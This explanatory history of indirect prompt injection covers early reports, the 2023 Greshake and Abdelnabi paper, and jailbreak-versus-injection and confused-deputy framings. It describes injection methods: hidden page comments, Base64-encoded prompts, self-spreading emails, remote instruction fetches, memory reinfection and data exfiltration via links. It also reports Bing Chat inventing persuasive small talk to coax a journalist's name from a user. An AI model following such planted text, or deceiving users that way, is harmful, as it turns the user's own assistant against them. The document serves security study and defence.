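# How indirect prompt injection recast language-model risk as a computer security problem

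## How language-model applications worked, and what safety meant, in early 2023

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. The attacker places instructions in material the model will later read on someone else's behalf, such as a web page, an email or a comment in computer code. If the attack works, the model follows those instructions as though its user had typed them. Kai Greshake and colleagues, from Saarland University, the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security and the firm sequire technology, described the attack in February 2023. They treated the application as the target and an outsider as the attacker, as computer security specialists usually do. Much research on language-model safety at that time dealt with the model itself, examining which requests it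 would refuse and whether its behaviour and aims matched what its developers or users intended, a property researchers call alignment.

### One sequence of text

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. Given a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₙ, it computes a probability for every possible next token, p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). The software around the model picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The longest sequence a model can take in at once is its context window. An early paper from the AI company Anthropic, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), used models with a window of 8,192 tokens, roughly 6,000 words of English.

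An LLM-integrated application is software in which a model reads outside content or calls other programs. Its developer usually writes a system prompt, a fixed text that the model receives before the user's input and that sets the task, tone and limits. *52 items tagged “promptinjection”*, a page of the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, preserves a December 2022 system prompt from Perplexity AI, a company that answered questions from web searches. It required an answer of at most 80 words, in a journalistic tone, that used only the search results provided and cited the relevant ones.

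Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise a web page of recipes. The application fetches the page, strips out the layout and adds the remaining text after the developer's system prompt and the user's request. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens. Any labels the application puts between the parts are tokens too. Askell and colleagues, for example, marked the human's turn in a conversation with a short plain-text label that anyone could have typed.

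The recipes are full of commands, such as "heat the oven" and "chop the onions." To summarize them well, the model must report these commands without acting on them. It has to rely on interpreting the text correctly, because the user's words don't arrive through a separate channel. If whoever wrote the page adds a sentence addressed to the assistant, the model receives it in the same input as the recipes and the user's request.

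In many applications the user does not even choose the page. Retrieval means that the application finds relevant text and adds it to the sequence. One common method turns the query and each stored passage into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its content, and favours passages whose vectors match the query's. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, gave the rule as

p(passage | query) ∝ exp(embed(passage) · embed(query)),

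where "embed" is the function that produces the vector. The score rises with the match in content. Nothing in it depends on who wrote the passage, or why.

Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI instead gave their model a search engine. At each step the model received the user's question, part of the current web page and a summary of its earlier actions, all as text. It had to respond with one command from a short list, such as running a Bing search, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. Ordinary code then carried out the command. This is an early form of a tool call, in which a model writes a request in an agreed format and another program executes it. Other tools let a model send email or query a database in the same way. An application that chooses and carries out a series of such actions towards a goal is called an agent.

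The WebGPT team marked links with rare bracket characters and replaced those characters wherever a page already contained them, so that page text could not pass for a link marker. They had no comparable treatment for sentences phrased as instructions. Their discussion of the risks of live web access covered what the model itself might do, but not pages written to steer it. They suggested that a model that could fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its answer. They judged the risk from WebGPT's actions very low, because it could only send searches and follow existing links.

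### Training models to follow instructions, and to refuse some

A model trained only to predict the next token of web text has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI addressed this problem in GPT-3. Contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for a further set of prompts. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which output a person would prefer. Finally, they adjusted the language model by reinforcement learning, a kind of automated trial and error, so that its outputs scored higher on the reward model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning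 from human feedback, or RLHF.

Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The trained models also followed instructions about computer code, and sometimes in languages other than English, although the training data contained very little of either. Ouyang and colleagues welcomed this as a sign that the models had learned to follow instructions in general. A general tendency to follow written instructions helps the developer of a summarising assistant, but it also helps an attacker who wants the assistant to follow instructions of their own.

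Ouyang and colleagues, by contrast, wrote that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models was that they followed the user's instructions in most cases, even when doing so could cause harm in the real world. They left the problem of getting models to refuse such instructions for later work.

Developers addressed that problem with refusal training, which teaches a model to decline requests they judge harmful. The following month, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described how Anthropic had done this. Some crowdworkers asked a model for ordinary help and, at each turn, chose the better of two replies. Others tried to provoke the model into using abusive language or helping with something like a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply so that the researchers could train the model to avoid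 such replies.

The two aims, helpfulness and harmlessness, conflicted. A preference model (Anthropic's term for the reward model) trained mainly on data for one did much worse than chance on the other. Training on a mixture of both solved most of this problem, and a language model trained for helpfulness alone was far easier to provoke than one trained for both. The adversary in all these red-teaming conversations was the user, so the training made the model cautious toward the user.

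### What "safe" meant for a chatbot

Both teams borrowed their vocabulary from Askell and colleagues, who in 2021 called an AI aligned if it was "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at any task that does no harm. An honest one gives accurate information and is right 80 per cent of the time when it claims 80 per cent confidence. A harmless one politely refuses to help with dangerous acts, such as building a bomb, and ideally recognises disguised requests for such help.

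People soon called that last demand resistance to jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to make a model produce what its safety training or filters forbid. By early 2023, a "safe" chatbot was, for most purposes, one that gave useful and accurate answers and refused bad requests however cleverly the user disguised them.

Askell and colleagues' simplest method for getting such behaviour involved no training on human feedback. They placed 14 invented conversations, totalling 4,600 words, at the start of the context window, and the models continued in the same helpful manner. The models often avoided harmful behaviour too, though none of the conversations contained a refusal. This is a strong demonstration of how far text in the context window can set a model's behaviour, and the text need not come from the developer to have this effect.

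In a passage on security that has held up well, an appendix to the paper says that Askell and colleagues had not selected their three criteria "with AI security in mind", and that some security features would have to lie outside the AI system itself. They also left open whether an assistant should be aligned to its users, its developers or humanity at large. This does not show that they foresaw prompt injection. They mentioned security against alteration and misuse, but their main concern was to limit the damage from an AI whose values were slightly wrong.

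### Prompt injection before 2023

The earliest known report of prompt injection came from Preamble, an AI safety start-up. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company wrote to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, and OpenAI confirmed receipt that day. Preamble had found that users could override GPT-3's guardrails in classification tasks by typing commands, which it called "command injection". The report stayed private until late September, when Preamble's Jon Cefalu announced its release in a comment on *Prompt injection extraction attacks against AI systems*, a blog post by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2022). Cefalu said one reason for the release was that people had begun to use the attack in the wild.

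The name has a separate origin. On 13 May 2022, the Twitter user @himbodhisattva wondered whether services built on GPT-3 might be vulnerable to "a prompt-injection attack". Willison came up with the same name that September, and Willison (2025) credits the earlier user.

Riley Goodside made the problem public on 11 September 2022 by posting a set of examples on Twitter. He gave GPT-3 a prompt that asked it to translate text from English into French. The text he supplied was an instruction to ignore the translation and print a taunt, and the model printed the taunt. It did so again after he added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain instructions meant to trick the model.

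Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, called this a security exploit the next day and proposed the name "prompt injection", which stuck. He explained that developers built products on GPT-3 by joining their own fixed text to whatever the user supplied. A translation service, for example, was a written instruction followed by the user's text. Anyone who could write a sentence was therefore a potential attacker. Willison compared the flaw to SQL injection, a much older attack on databases, and showed that an attacker could also make such a service output the developer's prompt. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) conceded that he knew how to prevent SQL injection but had no idea how to prevent prompt injection reliably.

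By then, strangers had attacked a deployed application. Remoteli.io, a site that listed remote jobs, ran a GPT-3 bot on Twitter that replied with cheerful generalities to posts about remote work. People tweeted the phrase "remote work" along with an instruction of their own, and the bot published absurd replies under the company's name. One person got it to recite its own instructions. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, several hundred people tried this before the bot shut down. The attackers typed their own messages, but they were not the bot's customers, and it processed their tweets only because they contained the phrase. This was already close to indirect injection, though Remoteli.io suffered little more than embarrassment.

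Security firms began to take an interest in prompt injection. In *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, written for the consultancy NCC Group, Selvi (2022) attributed the problem to joining instructions and data so that the underlying engine cannot tell them apart. In one of his examples, a forum uses a model to screen posts for hate speech, and someone adds an instruction to an abusive post telling the model to classify it as harmless. He advised companies that had not yet adopted such models to wait for a good countermeasure.

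*Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) measured how often two kinds of attack on language models succeeded. Goal hijacking makes the model drop its task and print a phrase chosen by the attacker, while prompt leaking makes it output the developer's prompt. Perez and Ribeiro took 35 application prompts from OpenAI's page of examples and put hostile text where the user's input would go. Against text-davinci-002, the most capable of the five GPT-3 versions they tried, hijacking had an attack success rate of 58.6 per cent with a standard target phrase, and leaking had a rate of 23.6 per cent.

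These results come from the better set-ups, and the wording mattered a great deal. The plainest request for the prompt succeeded 2.9 per cent of the time. Hijacking tended to work more often on stronger models, but not consistently. It succeeded in 13.8 per cent of attempts on the weakest version, and the second-weakest was hijacked more often than the next one up. Most of the rise came between two successive releases of the largest model, from 30.5 to 58.6 per cent. A plausible explanation is that the newer release followed instructions better, including the attacker's.

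Perez and Ribeiro presented the work at a workshop on machine-learning safety, called their test software an alignment framework and described the hijacked GPT-3 as "misaligned". They worried about malicious users. In late 2022, researchers could still treat an attack on an application as a failure of the model's alignment, and the choice of words made little practical difference. Nearly all the attacks up to that point were direct prompt injections, in which the person typing to an application overrides its developer's instructions. Hijacking a translation app this way mostly produces a silly translation, and the developer is mildly embarrassed or loses a secret prompt.

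On 7 February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot inside its search engine that ran searches, read the results and composed answers from them. Perplexity already worked in a similar way, but Bing reached far more people. Greshake and colleagues noted that models were already in use in search engines and programming tools, in an abstract that Schneier (2023) shared that March in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*. The first well-known injection against Bing Chat was still a direct one. Within days of the launch, a Stanford student typed prompts that got it to reveal its internal guidelines and its code name, Sydney. But the model now also read text from web pages, which anyone can publish.

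## The 2023 paper that defined indirect prompt injection

In mid-February 2023, about a week after Microsoft launched Bing Chat, Kai Greshake called Christoph Endres. Greshake worked for sequire technology, a computer security start-up in Saarbrücken that Endres had founded. He said he had found something but thought it was "too big for my blog", as Endres recalled in an interview with Baus (2025), *How the Startup Sequire Technology Is Shaping Security Standards for Language Models*. That night, Endres called a faculty member of the nearby CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security at home and asked for a meeting with its experts.

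At that point they had only a hypothesis that applications built around language models could be attacked through the text they read. Sahar Abdelnabi, one of the CISPA researchers, told Koltermann (2023), in *Security vulnerabilities in AI chatbots uncovered …*, that the group ran its first experiments, found that the attack worked, and wrote up the results within a week. They hurried because so many people were talking about chatbots. Abdelnabi's colleagues Thorsten Holz and Mario Fritz joined the project, as did Shailesh Mishra of Saarland University.

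### From mock application to Bing Chat

The group released the paper's first version on 23 February under the title *More than you've asked for*. It contained six demonstrations, all on a mock application that the group had built on text-davinci-003, a successor to the GPT-3 model that Perez and Ribeiro had hijacked most easily. In *Compromising LLMs*, their slides for the Black Hat security conference that August, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described the attacks as "speculative" at the time of this first version.

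The researchers had good reason to be modest, because they did not yet have access to Bing Chat and did not know how well the attack would work on models trained with RLHF, as reported in Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing's AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*. Better-trained models could conceivably have ignored stray instructions, and the problem would then have faded as companies adopted them.

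The group gained access to Bing Chat soon after the release. By 1 March it had a public demonstration, which Willison (2023) shared in *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*, commenting that letting chatbots consume text from untrusted sources was "a huge recipe for trouble". The second version, released in May under the new title *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), added tests on Bing Chat, on a mock application built on OpenAI's newer model GPT-4, and on GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code while a programmer types. GPT-4 had gone through RLHF intended to make it safer, and Bing Chat ran on GPT-4, but both followed injected instructions. The group still said it was unclear how far RLHF could reduce such attacks, but its tests had now shown that a commercial product was vulnerable.

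The final version appeared on 30 November 2023 at a workshop on artificial intelligence and security in Copenhagen, where it won the Best Paper Award, according to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2023). It lists Abdelnabi first and Greshake second, reversing their order in the May version, which noted that they had contributed equally. Endres told Baus that other researchers had cited the paper nearly 500 times by August 2025.

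### How hostile text arrives, and whom it harms

A threat model specifies who attacks, what they can do, whom they harm and what is to be protected. In Greshake and colleagues' threat model, the attacker cannot type into the victim's chat window or change the language model. They can only write text where an application may read it, or send it to the application directly.

The authors called delivery passive when the attacker leaves the text where an application is likely to find it. The attacker can put it on a web page or in a social media post, and can use search engine optimisation to raise the page in search results. For a coding assistant, the attacker can put the text in a code package that programmers download. An assistant that searches a company's own files can pick it up from a single poisoned document.

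In active delivery, the attacker sends the text, usually by email, to someone whose mail a model processes. The recipient does not have to open the message if a spam filter or personal assistant reads it first.

In user-driven delivery, the victim unknowingly enters the attacker's instructions into the model. For example, someone copies a passage from the attacker's website and pastes it into ChatGPT, unaware that the site has added instructions to the copied text. An attacker can also promote an amusing prompt in a language the victim cannot read. As in a direct injection, the user enters the instructions, but here someone else wrote them to work against the user.

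The paper's fourth category, hidden injection, covers ways to conceal the injected text. An attacker can encode it, place it in an image, or have the model run a small program whose output contains the real instructions. A short instruction can also make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. This category overlaps with the other three because an email or web page can carry either a concealed or a plain injection.

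Attacks also differ in whom they target. An attacker may poison a popular page without caring who reads it, email a chosen recipient, or poison pages on a narrow subject to reach whoever asks about it. Some attacks target automated systems that process mail or screen for spam with little supervision, rather than any human reader. Others target the company running the model by making the model do large amounts of useless work.

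### Six threats and three security properties

Greshake and colleagues adapted their list of threats from earlier classifications of cyberattacks. Information gathering means obtaining private data, such as passwords or the contents of a chat. Fraud covers scams that the assistant presents to its user. In an intrusion, the attacker gains lasting or privileged control over the model or the systems connected to it. Malware includes ordinary malicious software that the assistant recommends, as well as injected text that copies itself from one model to another. Manipulated content is a wrong, slanted or incomplete answer. An attack on availability makes the assistant slow, useless or silent.

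The paper classifies attacks by the threat they pose, whereas researchers often classify jailbreaks by technique. This was a sensible way to make the scheme survive improvements in techniques and models. One of the paper's attacks made Bing Chat return links without an answer by exploiting its inability to repeat a special marker that signals the end of a text. Microsoft could remove that quirk at any time, but the same harm would still be possible if someone found another way to cause it.

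Listing threats by harm doesn't show a developer where to intervene to defend a system. A stolen password and a false summary are different threats, but both may begin with the same poisoned web page. The list also goes well beyond the experiments. The authors thought it conceivable to map every known cybersecurity threat onto these applications, and they argued for some entries, such as automated defamation, by analogy. They withheld examples of automated defamation because the subject was sensitive.

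Security specialists have an older way of sorting harms, by the property of a system that an attack violates. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read the data. Integrity means only authorised people can change the data or what the system does with it. Availability means authorised users can reach the system when they need it. Specialists call these properties the CIA triad, after their initials.

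The paper used some of this vocabulary but did not organise its six threats by it. Two years later, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) used the vocabulary to organise a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and took many of its examples of indirect injection from the paper. NIST uses "privacy" where the triad has "confidentiality". NIST counts an attack as an integrity violation if the attack makes a system perform badly against its intended objectives and produce output that serves the attacker's objectives. The table applies these definitions to the demonstrations in the paper's May version.

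| Threat | What the authors demonstrated | Where | Property violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | The assistant coaxes a name out of the user and puts it in a link | Mock application, Bing Chat | Confidentiality and integrity |
| Fraud | A false prize that leads to a request for a password | Bing Chat | Integrity, then confidentiality |
| Malware | Malicious links in answers; an email that copies itself | Bing Chat; GPT-4 mock application | Integrity |
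| Intrusion | Orders from a remote server; reinfection from memory; altered code suggestions | GPT-4 mock application; GitHub Copilot | Integrity, with the others at risk |
| Manipulated content | False summaries, slanted answers, suppressed sources, covert advertising | Bing Chat | Integrity |
| Availability | Time-outs, empty answers, ruined searches | Bing Chat | Availability |

Integrity appears in almost every row because the model usually has to start acting for the attacker before anything else can go wrong. NIST describes the theft of a user's name as a combined integrity and privacy attack, because the assistant first manipulates the user and then leaks what it has learned. NIST has no separate entries for remote control or persistence in memory. Both violate integrity under its definitions, but an attacker would probably use them for some other goal, such as reading the victim's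 mail over several weeks.

### The mock applications

The mock application was a chat assistant with a set of tools. Depending on the test, it could search the web, view the page the user had open, fetch a web address, read and send email, look up contacts, or store notes in a simple memory. Each tool returned content the authors had prepared, without reaching the outside world, and the application ignored unrelated queries. A search for Albert Einstein, for instance, returned a copy of a Wikipedia article with an injection added.

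For text-davinci-003, the researchers used ReAct, a method in which the model writes a short piece of reasoning, names a tool, reads the result and continues. GPT-4 needed only a plain description of the tools.

All tests on the mock applications ran at a sampling temperature of 0. Temperature is a setting, T, in the step that picks the next token. The model gives each possible token i a score zᵢ, and the software picks that token with probability

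pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

As the temperature T approaches 0, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1, so the same input should produce the same output each time. This makes a demonstration easy to reproduce, but repeating it provides hardly any new evidence. A success at temperature 0 shows that one wording worked in one prepared situation, and the attack might have failed with a slightly different page or question.

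In the email demonstration, the user asks the assistant to check for new mail. One message contains instructions addressed to any digital assistant that reads it. The assistant looks up the user's contacts and emails each of them the same instructions. If the recipients had similar assistants, the message could keep spreading, as a computer worm does. The demonstration covered only the first round, with an address book of three names that included the user's and the sender's. The assistant also told the user that it had followed the instructions in the email, which a real attacker would have wanted to prevent.

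The remote-control demonstration started with a model that an earlier injection had already compromised. The injection contained an instruction to check a web address for updates before answering each request. When the user asked for a summary of a web page about birds, the model first fetched the attacker's latest instructions, which were to talk like a pirate, and then summarised the page in a pirate accent. The accent was a harmless stand-in for whatever an attacker might want. Since the attacker can change the instructions at any time, one successful injection could lead to many different attacks.

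An injection could persist between sessions through the assistant's notes. During a compromised session, the model saved part of the injected instructions to its memory. The researchers then reset the assistant, which behaved normally until the user asked it to read its notes on the last conversation. It read them and began talking like a pirate again. This reinfection required the user to ask for the notes, but people do ask an assistant with a memory to use it.

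The Einstein article carried a multi-stage attack. The authors hid a short injection in a comment in the middle of the page's source text, where an ordinary reader would not see it. The injection instructed the model to search for a meaningless keyword. That search returned a second set of instructions, which could be as long and blatant as the attacker liked because the user would never see them. The assistant then gave Einstein's birthplace in pirate dialect.

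Greshake and colleagues told the Black Hat audience that an injection can work when it makes up only about 1 per cent of the model's context. An attacker therefore does not need to control a whole page, since a comment under somebody else's article could be enough.

The mock GPT-4 application passed emails, web pages and stored notes to the model as system messages, as Greshake and colleagues explain in their appendix. This probably helped the attacks. OpenAI's chat format gives every message a role, and developers normally use the "system" role for their own instructions, so a hostile email reached GPT-4 labelled as if it came from the developer. The application's initial prompt told the model to avoid prompt injections, but the attacks worked anyway. The results do not show how GPT-4 would have treated the same email under a less authoritative label.

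This matters because when OpenAI published the format in March, its developers wrote that labelling the source of each piece of text gave "an opportunity to mitigate and eventually solve injections", as Vice reported. The mock application was not a fair test of that idea. The results from Bing Chat are stronger evidence because Microsoft, not the attackers, decided how the model received web pages.

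### Bing Chat and GitHub Copilot

The authors used Bing Chat through an optional sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, where it could read the page the user had open. They wrote injections into comments in web pages stored on their own computers, opened those pages in Edge, and started a conversation in the sidebar. This let them test a real product without putting hostile text on the public internet.

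Greshake told Vice that Bing read some of the page's content as soon as a sidebar conversation began. The injection stayed active until the user cleared the conversation and closed the page. Greshake and colleagues found that the model followed the injected instructions for the whole session in most of the tests. They also found that instructions Bing Chat blocked when a user typed them could get through when placed on a web page.

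In one test, the researchers tried to extract a user's real name through Bing Chat. They had in mind a government trying to identify journalists or whistle-blowers by poisoning a page they were likely to visit. One of the researchers played the user and asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked whether the user had any plans and what kind of work they did. When the user said they were a journalist, it asked about topics and pen names. Once it had a name, it offered a link to a supposedly exclusive website and a personal access code, which was a scrambled version of the name. Clicking the link would have sent the name to the attacker. Security specialists call this exfiltration, the movement of private data out of a system to an unauthorised party.

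The injected text for that session had asked the model to persuade the user without arousing suspicion, but it suggested no topics or techniques. Bing Chat came up with the small talk by itself. The same thing happened in other tests. An injection about a false gift card did not mention urgency, but the chatbot told its user to hurry because the offer would soon expire. When asked only to get the user to follow a link, it presented the link as an urgent browser security update. An attacker could state a goal and leave the model to work out the steps, whereas earlier malicious software did only what a programmer had specified.

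The paper includes no study of how well this would work on real people. The "user" was a researcher who wanted to see what would happen next and answered each question helpfully. Greshake and colleagues admit that the model sometimes made blatant requests or gave answers that few people would believe. By August they had removed the need for a click. Their Black Hat slides show a version in which the private data forms part of an image's web address, so the chat window sends the data when it automatically requests the image.

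In other tests, injections interfered with Bing Chat's search answers. One made it summarize its search results falsely. Another made it avoid mentioning Einstein's Nobel Prize and deny that he had won it when asked. A third told it to suppress the *New York Times*. When the user asked why the newspaper was untrustworthy, the chatbot ran more searches for supporting evidence and cited an article about the *Times* losing its verification badge on Twitter, which had nothing to do with its reliability.

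The researchers also injected short biographies of an imaginary liberal user and an imaginary conservative user, with instructions to agree with the user's views. Neither biography mentioned the pandemic. Asked how Donald Trump had handled Covid-19, Bing Chat told the liberal user about a chaotic failure and the conservative user about courageous leadership, and it attributed both answers to web search results. A user who saw only one of these answers would have had little reason to suspect manipulation, because citations normally make an answer look more reliable.

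These manipulations are easier to interpret where the authors also ran Bing Chat without an injection. In the Einstein test, for example, it summarised one of the articles correctly when nothing was injected. Even so, the authors could not determine whether the injected text alone caused the later error or whether the chatbot's own earlier false statements, which were still in its context window, also contributed.

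The attacks on availability gave mixed results. Bing Chat often timed out when an injection told it to complete a long series of pointless tasks before each reply. Telling it not to search "often succeeded, although not consistently". Another injection told it to replace the letters of each search query with lookalike characters from other alphabets, so that the query looked normal but found nothing useful. In a session on 4 April 2023, the chatbot's first cited source was a website about time and dates, apparently because "2023" was the only part of the query left intact. Sometimes the model made up an answer to the original question and cited these irrelevant sources for it.

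The researchers also tried an encoded injection on Bing Chat. They converted an earlier attack into Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits that most people can't read. The prompt included only a brief request to decode the string, and the researchers were surprised when the model decoded it and followed the instructions inside. A filter that looked for suspicious English phrases would have found none in the encoded part.

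GitHub Copilot was much harder to influence. Copilot gathers snippets from files the programmer has recently used and gives them to its model along with the code being written. The researchers put an injection in a comment in one file, opened a second file beside it, and changed Copilot's suggestions there. This worked in small examples but depended heavily on the surrounding code. In larger projects the effect was "significantly reduced", though they give no figures. GitHub had not published its rules for choosing snippets, so the injection may often have failed to reach the model.

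Importing a hostile package already gives its author a way to run code on the programmer's machine, so even a reliable attack on Copilot would have added less danger than it seems. The researchers thought the added danger was that the injection would be harder to detect, because automated tests do not examine comments and someone would have to notice it by reading the code.

### What the authors did not measure

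The paper contains no attack success rates. Perez and Ribeiro could count successes because each attempt was a single exchange with a fixed goal, but Greshake and colleagues were studying conversations that could go in many directions. To quantify success properly, they would have had to measure how often users' questions trigger the injection, how long its effect lasts, how convincing the result is, and how much all of this varies with the topic and wording. They left that for later work and described their results with words such as "often" and "in most cases".

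The researchers reported that the attacks took little effort. Many of the injections worked on the first attempt, and the researchers left the spelling and grammatical mistakes from their first drafts in place to show this. This evidence is informal, but it makes it less likely that they had searched through hundreds of failures for a few successes.

A trust boundary is the line in a system where content from a less trusted source enters a more trusted part. One clearly successful attack is enough to show that Bing Chat did not enforce such a boundary between web pages and its own instructions, and the paper demonstrates many. But the demonstrations don't measure how often an attack works, how many people it reaches or how badly it affects them, so they can't be used to estimate how much harm attackers would do.

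The researchers also did not test whether a search engine would retrieve their injections. They responsibly kept them out of any public source that other people's assistants might retrieve, so the sidebar always received the poisoned page because the tester had opened it. In a real attack through search, the search engine would first have to find the page, rank it highly and pass the relevant part to the model. The researchers believed this would work and pointed to anecdotes, including cases of people who had put instructions for Bing Chat on their own websites.

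Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, told MIT Technology Review for *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023) that he had added a line in white text to his online biography asking Bing to include the word "cow" in its output. GPT-4 later generated a biography of him which said that he had received several awards, but none for his work with cows. This shows that a sentence on a public page could reach the model and affect its answer without anyone opening the page in a sidebar, though one harmless success doesn't establish how often that happens.

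The authors had no access to two of the products most relevant to the paper's more harmful scenarios, ChatGPT's plug-ins, which connected it to other services, and Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that could read and write email. They therefore demonstrated the self-copying email only in the mock application, which made generous use of system messages. They also could not test the version of GPT-4 that accepted images, so they used LLaVA, a smaller model that accepted them, to test a later addition to the list, images that carry instructions.

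Practitioners still took the work seriously. When the group presented it at Black Hat, Willison wrote in *Compromising LLMs* that the paper was the most thorough review of prompt injection he had seen.

### Disclosure, and whether the flaw was new

Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the vendor before they publish, so that the vendor can fix it first. The February version of this paper came out before any vendor was notified, because it concerned a mock application that had no vendor. Greshake and colleagues say they informed OpenAI, Microsoft and the German Federal Office for Information Security once the attacks worked on Bing Chat.

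Microsoft told Vice that it was taking "appropriate action to help protect customers" and that the technique worked only in the preview version of Edge. Microsoft addressed the sidebar but not the more general problem of a model that reads web pages. OpenAI did not respond to Vice's request for comment.

In their ethics section, Greshake and colleagues wrote that it was "a grey area" whether they had found a completely undiscovered vulnerability by the standards of classical computer security, because it was already well known that prompts could easily steer these models. They described their contribution as an account of new ways to deliver the prompts and the security consequences.

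This is more cautious and more accurate than their introduction, which calls indirect injection "a completely uninvestigated attack vector". Selvi had already described a forum post that instructs the model screening it, and strangers had already hijacked Remoteli.io's Twitter bot. But nobody had separated the attacker from the user as a general principle, worked through the consequences for assistants with search, email and memory, and demonstrated several of them on a major company's product. Endres went further in 2025 and told Baus that the popular joke about telling a chatbot to forget its previous instructions "was us", but Riley Goodside had posted examples of that kind five months before the first version of the group's paper.

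Endres's explanation of why the disclosure did not lead to an ordinary repair was better supported. He said the weakness lies in the way language models operate, so there was no coding mistake for a programmer to patch. In August 2023, about six months after the first report, Koltermann wrote that the vendors had not yet been able to fix the vulnerabilities completely.

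## How injection differs from jailbreaking, and why refusals do not stop it

When Greshake and colleagues tested Bing Chat, OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests, and Microsoft appeared to have added filters, but the injections still worked. These protections may have been weak, since people kept finding new jailbreaks, but OpenAI and Microsoft had also designed them to stop a different attacker.

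### Who attacks whom

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get something from the model that the developer's policy forbids. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that the attacker is typically the user, who controls the input directly. In an indirect injection, the user has asked for nothing improper, and an outsider uses the user's own assistant against them.

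| | Jailbreak | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The user | An outsider who can write text the application may read |
| Victim | The developer, and anyone the forbidden output helps to harm | Usually the user, sometimes the company running the application |
| What is to be protected | The developer's policy on what the model may produce | The user's data, accounts and answers, and the user's control of the assistant |
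| What counts as success | The model produces something its training or filters forbid | The assistant does something for the outsider that the user did not ask for |

Direct prompt injection shares features with both jailbreaking and indirect injection. The user is the attacker, as in a jailbreak, but the attack targets one developer's instructions and may have nothing to do with the model's safety training. For example, a customer who gets a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor has broken only the shop's rules.

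The defences that make sense depend on who the attacker is. A company can warn or ban a user who keeps attempting jailbreaks. An attacker who plants instructions on a web page may have no account to ban, and ending the session would cut off the victim instead.

### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

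Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory. Customers ran it on their own code and could name a file to receive debugging output. The company also wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so it let the compiler write files in the system directory, where the statistics were stored. Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the file for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

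Every part had worked as its programmers intended. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not keep the two separate. It used the company's permission to carry out the customer's request.

The obvious fixes were inadequate. Checking for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and banning all writes to the directory would have blocked people who were entitled to write there. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. To make the compiler write to the billing file, the customer would have had to supply a capability for that file, which the customer did not have.

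An email assistant is in much the same position as the compiler. The user has given it permission to read and send mail. A stranger has no such permission but can send the user a message that the assistant will read. If the assistant follows an instruction in that message to forward a private document, it does so with the user's authority, and the mail server receives a valid request from an authorised program.

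Hardy also concluded that the compiler's code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when the company gave the compiler its extra permission. Language-model applications can become dangerous in the same way. A translation service that follows stray instructions prints nonsense, but once a developer connects the same model to a mailbox, an attacker can use the same weakness to steal mail.

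The comparison is limited because a language model can make an earlier mistake than the compiler did, by treating part of a document as a command. The compiler correctly treated the customer's file name as a file name, and the only confusion was over whose permission applied. It received the file name in a known place, whereas a model has to work out from the text itself which sentences are instructions and who gave them. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), which also uses Hardy's term, points out that a model resolves conflicting instructions through learned rules of thumb, with no hard constraint to fall back on.

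### A dispute over the words

People often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" interchangeably. Willison (2024) objected to this in a March post, *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, which appears in full in his collected series *Prompt injection* (2025). He defines prompt injection as an attack on an application that works by joining untrusted input to a developer's trusted prompt, and jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into the model itself. If nobody has mixed trusted and untrusted text, there is no prompt injection. Willison chose the name because SQL injection involves the same kind of mixing.

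Willison wanted to keep the two terms distinct because the stakes differ. He wrote that the usual result of a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot. The worst was a crime that the user could not have committed without the model's help, and he had not heard of a real example. That assessment is now dated because models have become much more capable. His account of injection has held up better. The damage depends on what the application can do, and an assistant with access to private mail can do a great deal of harm.

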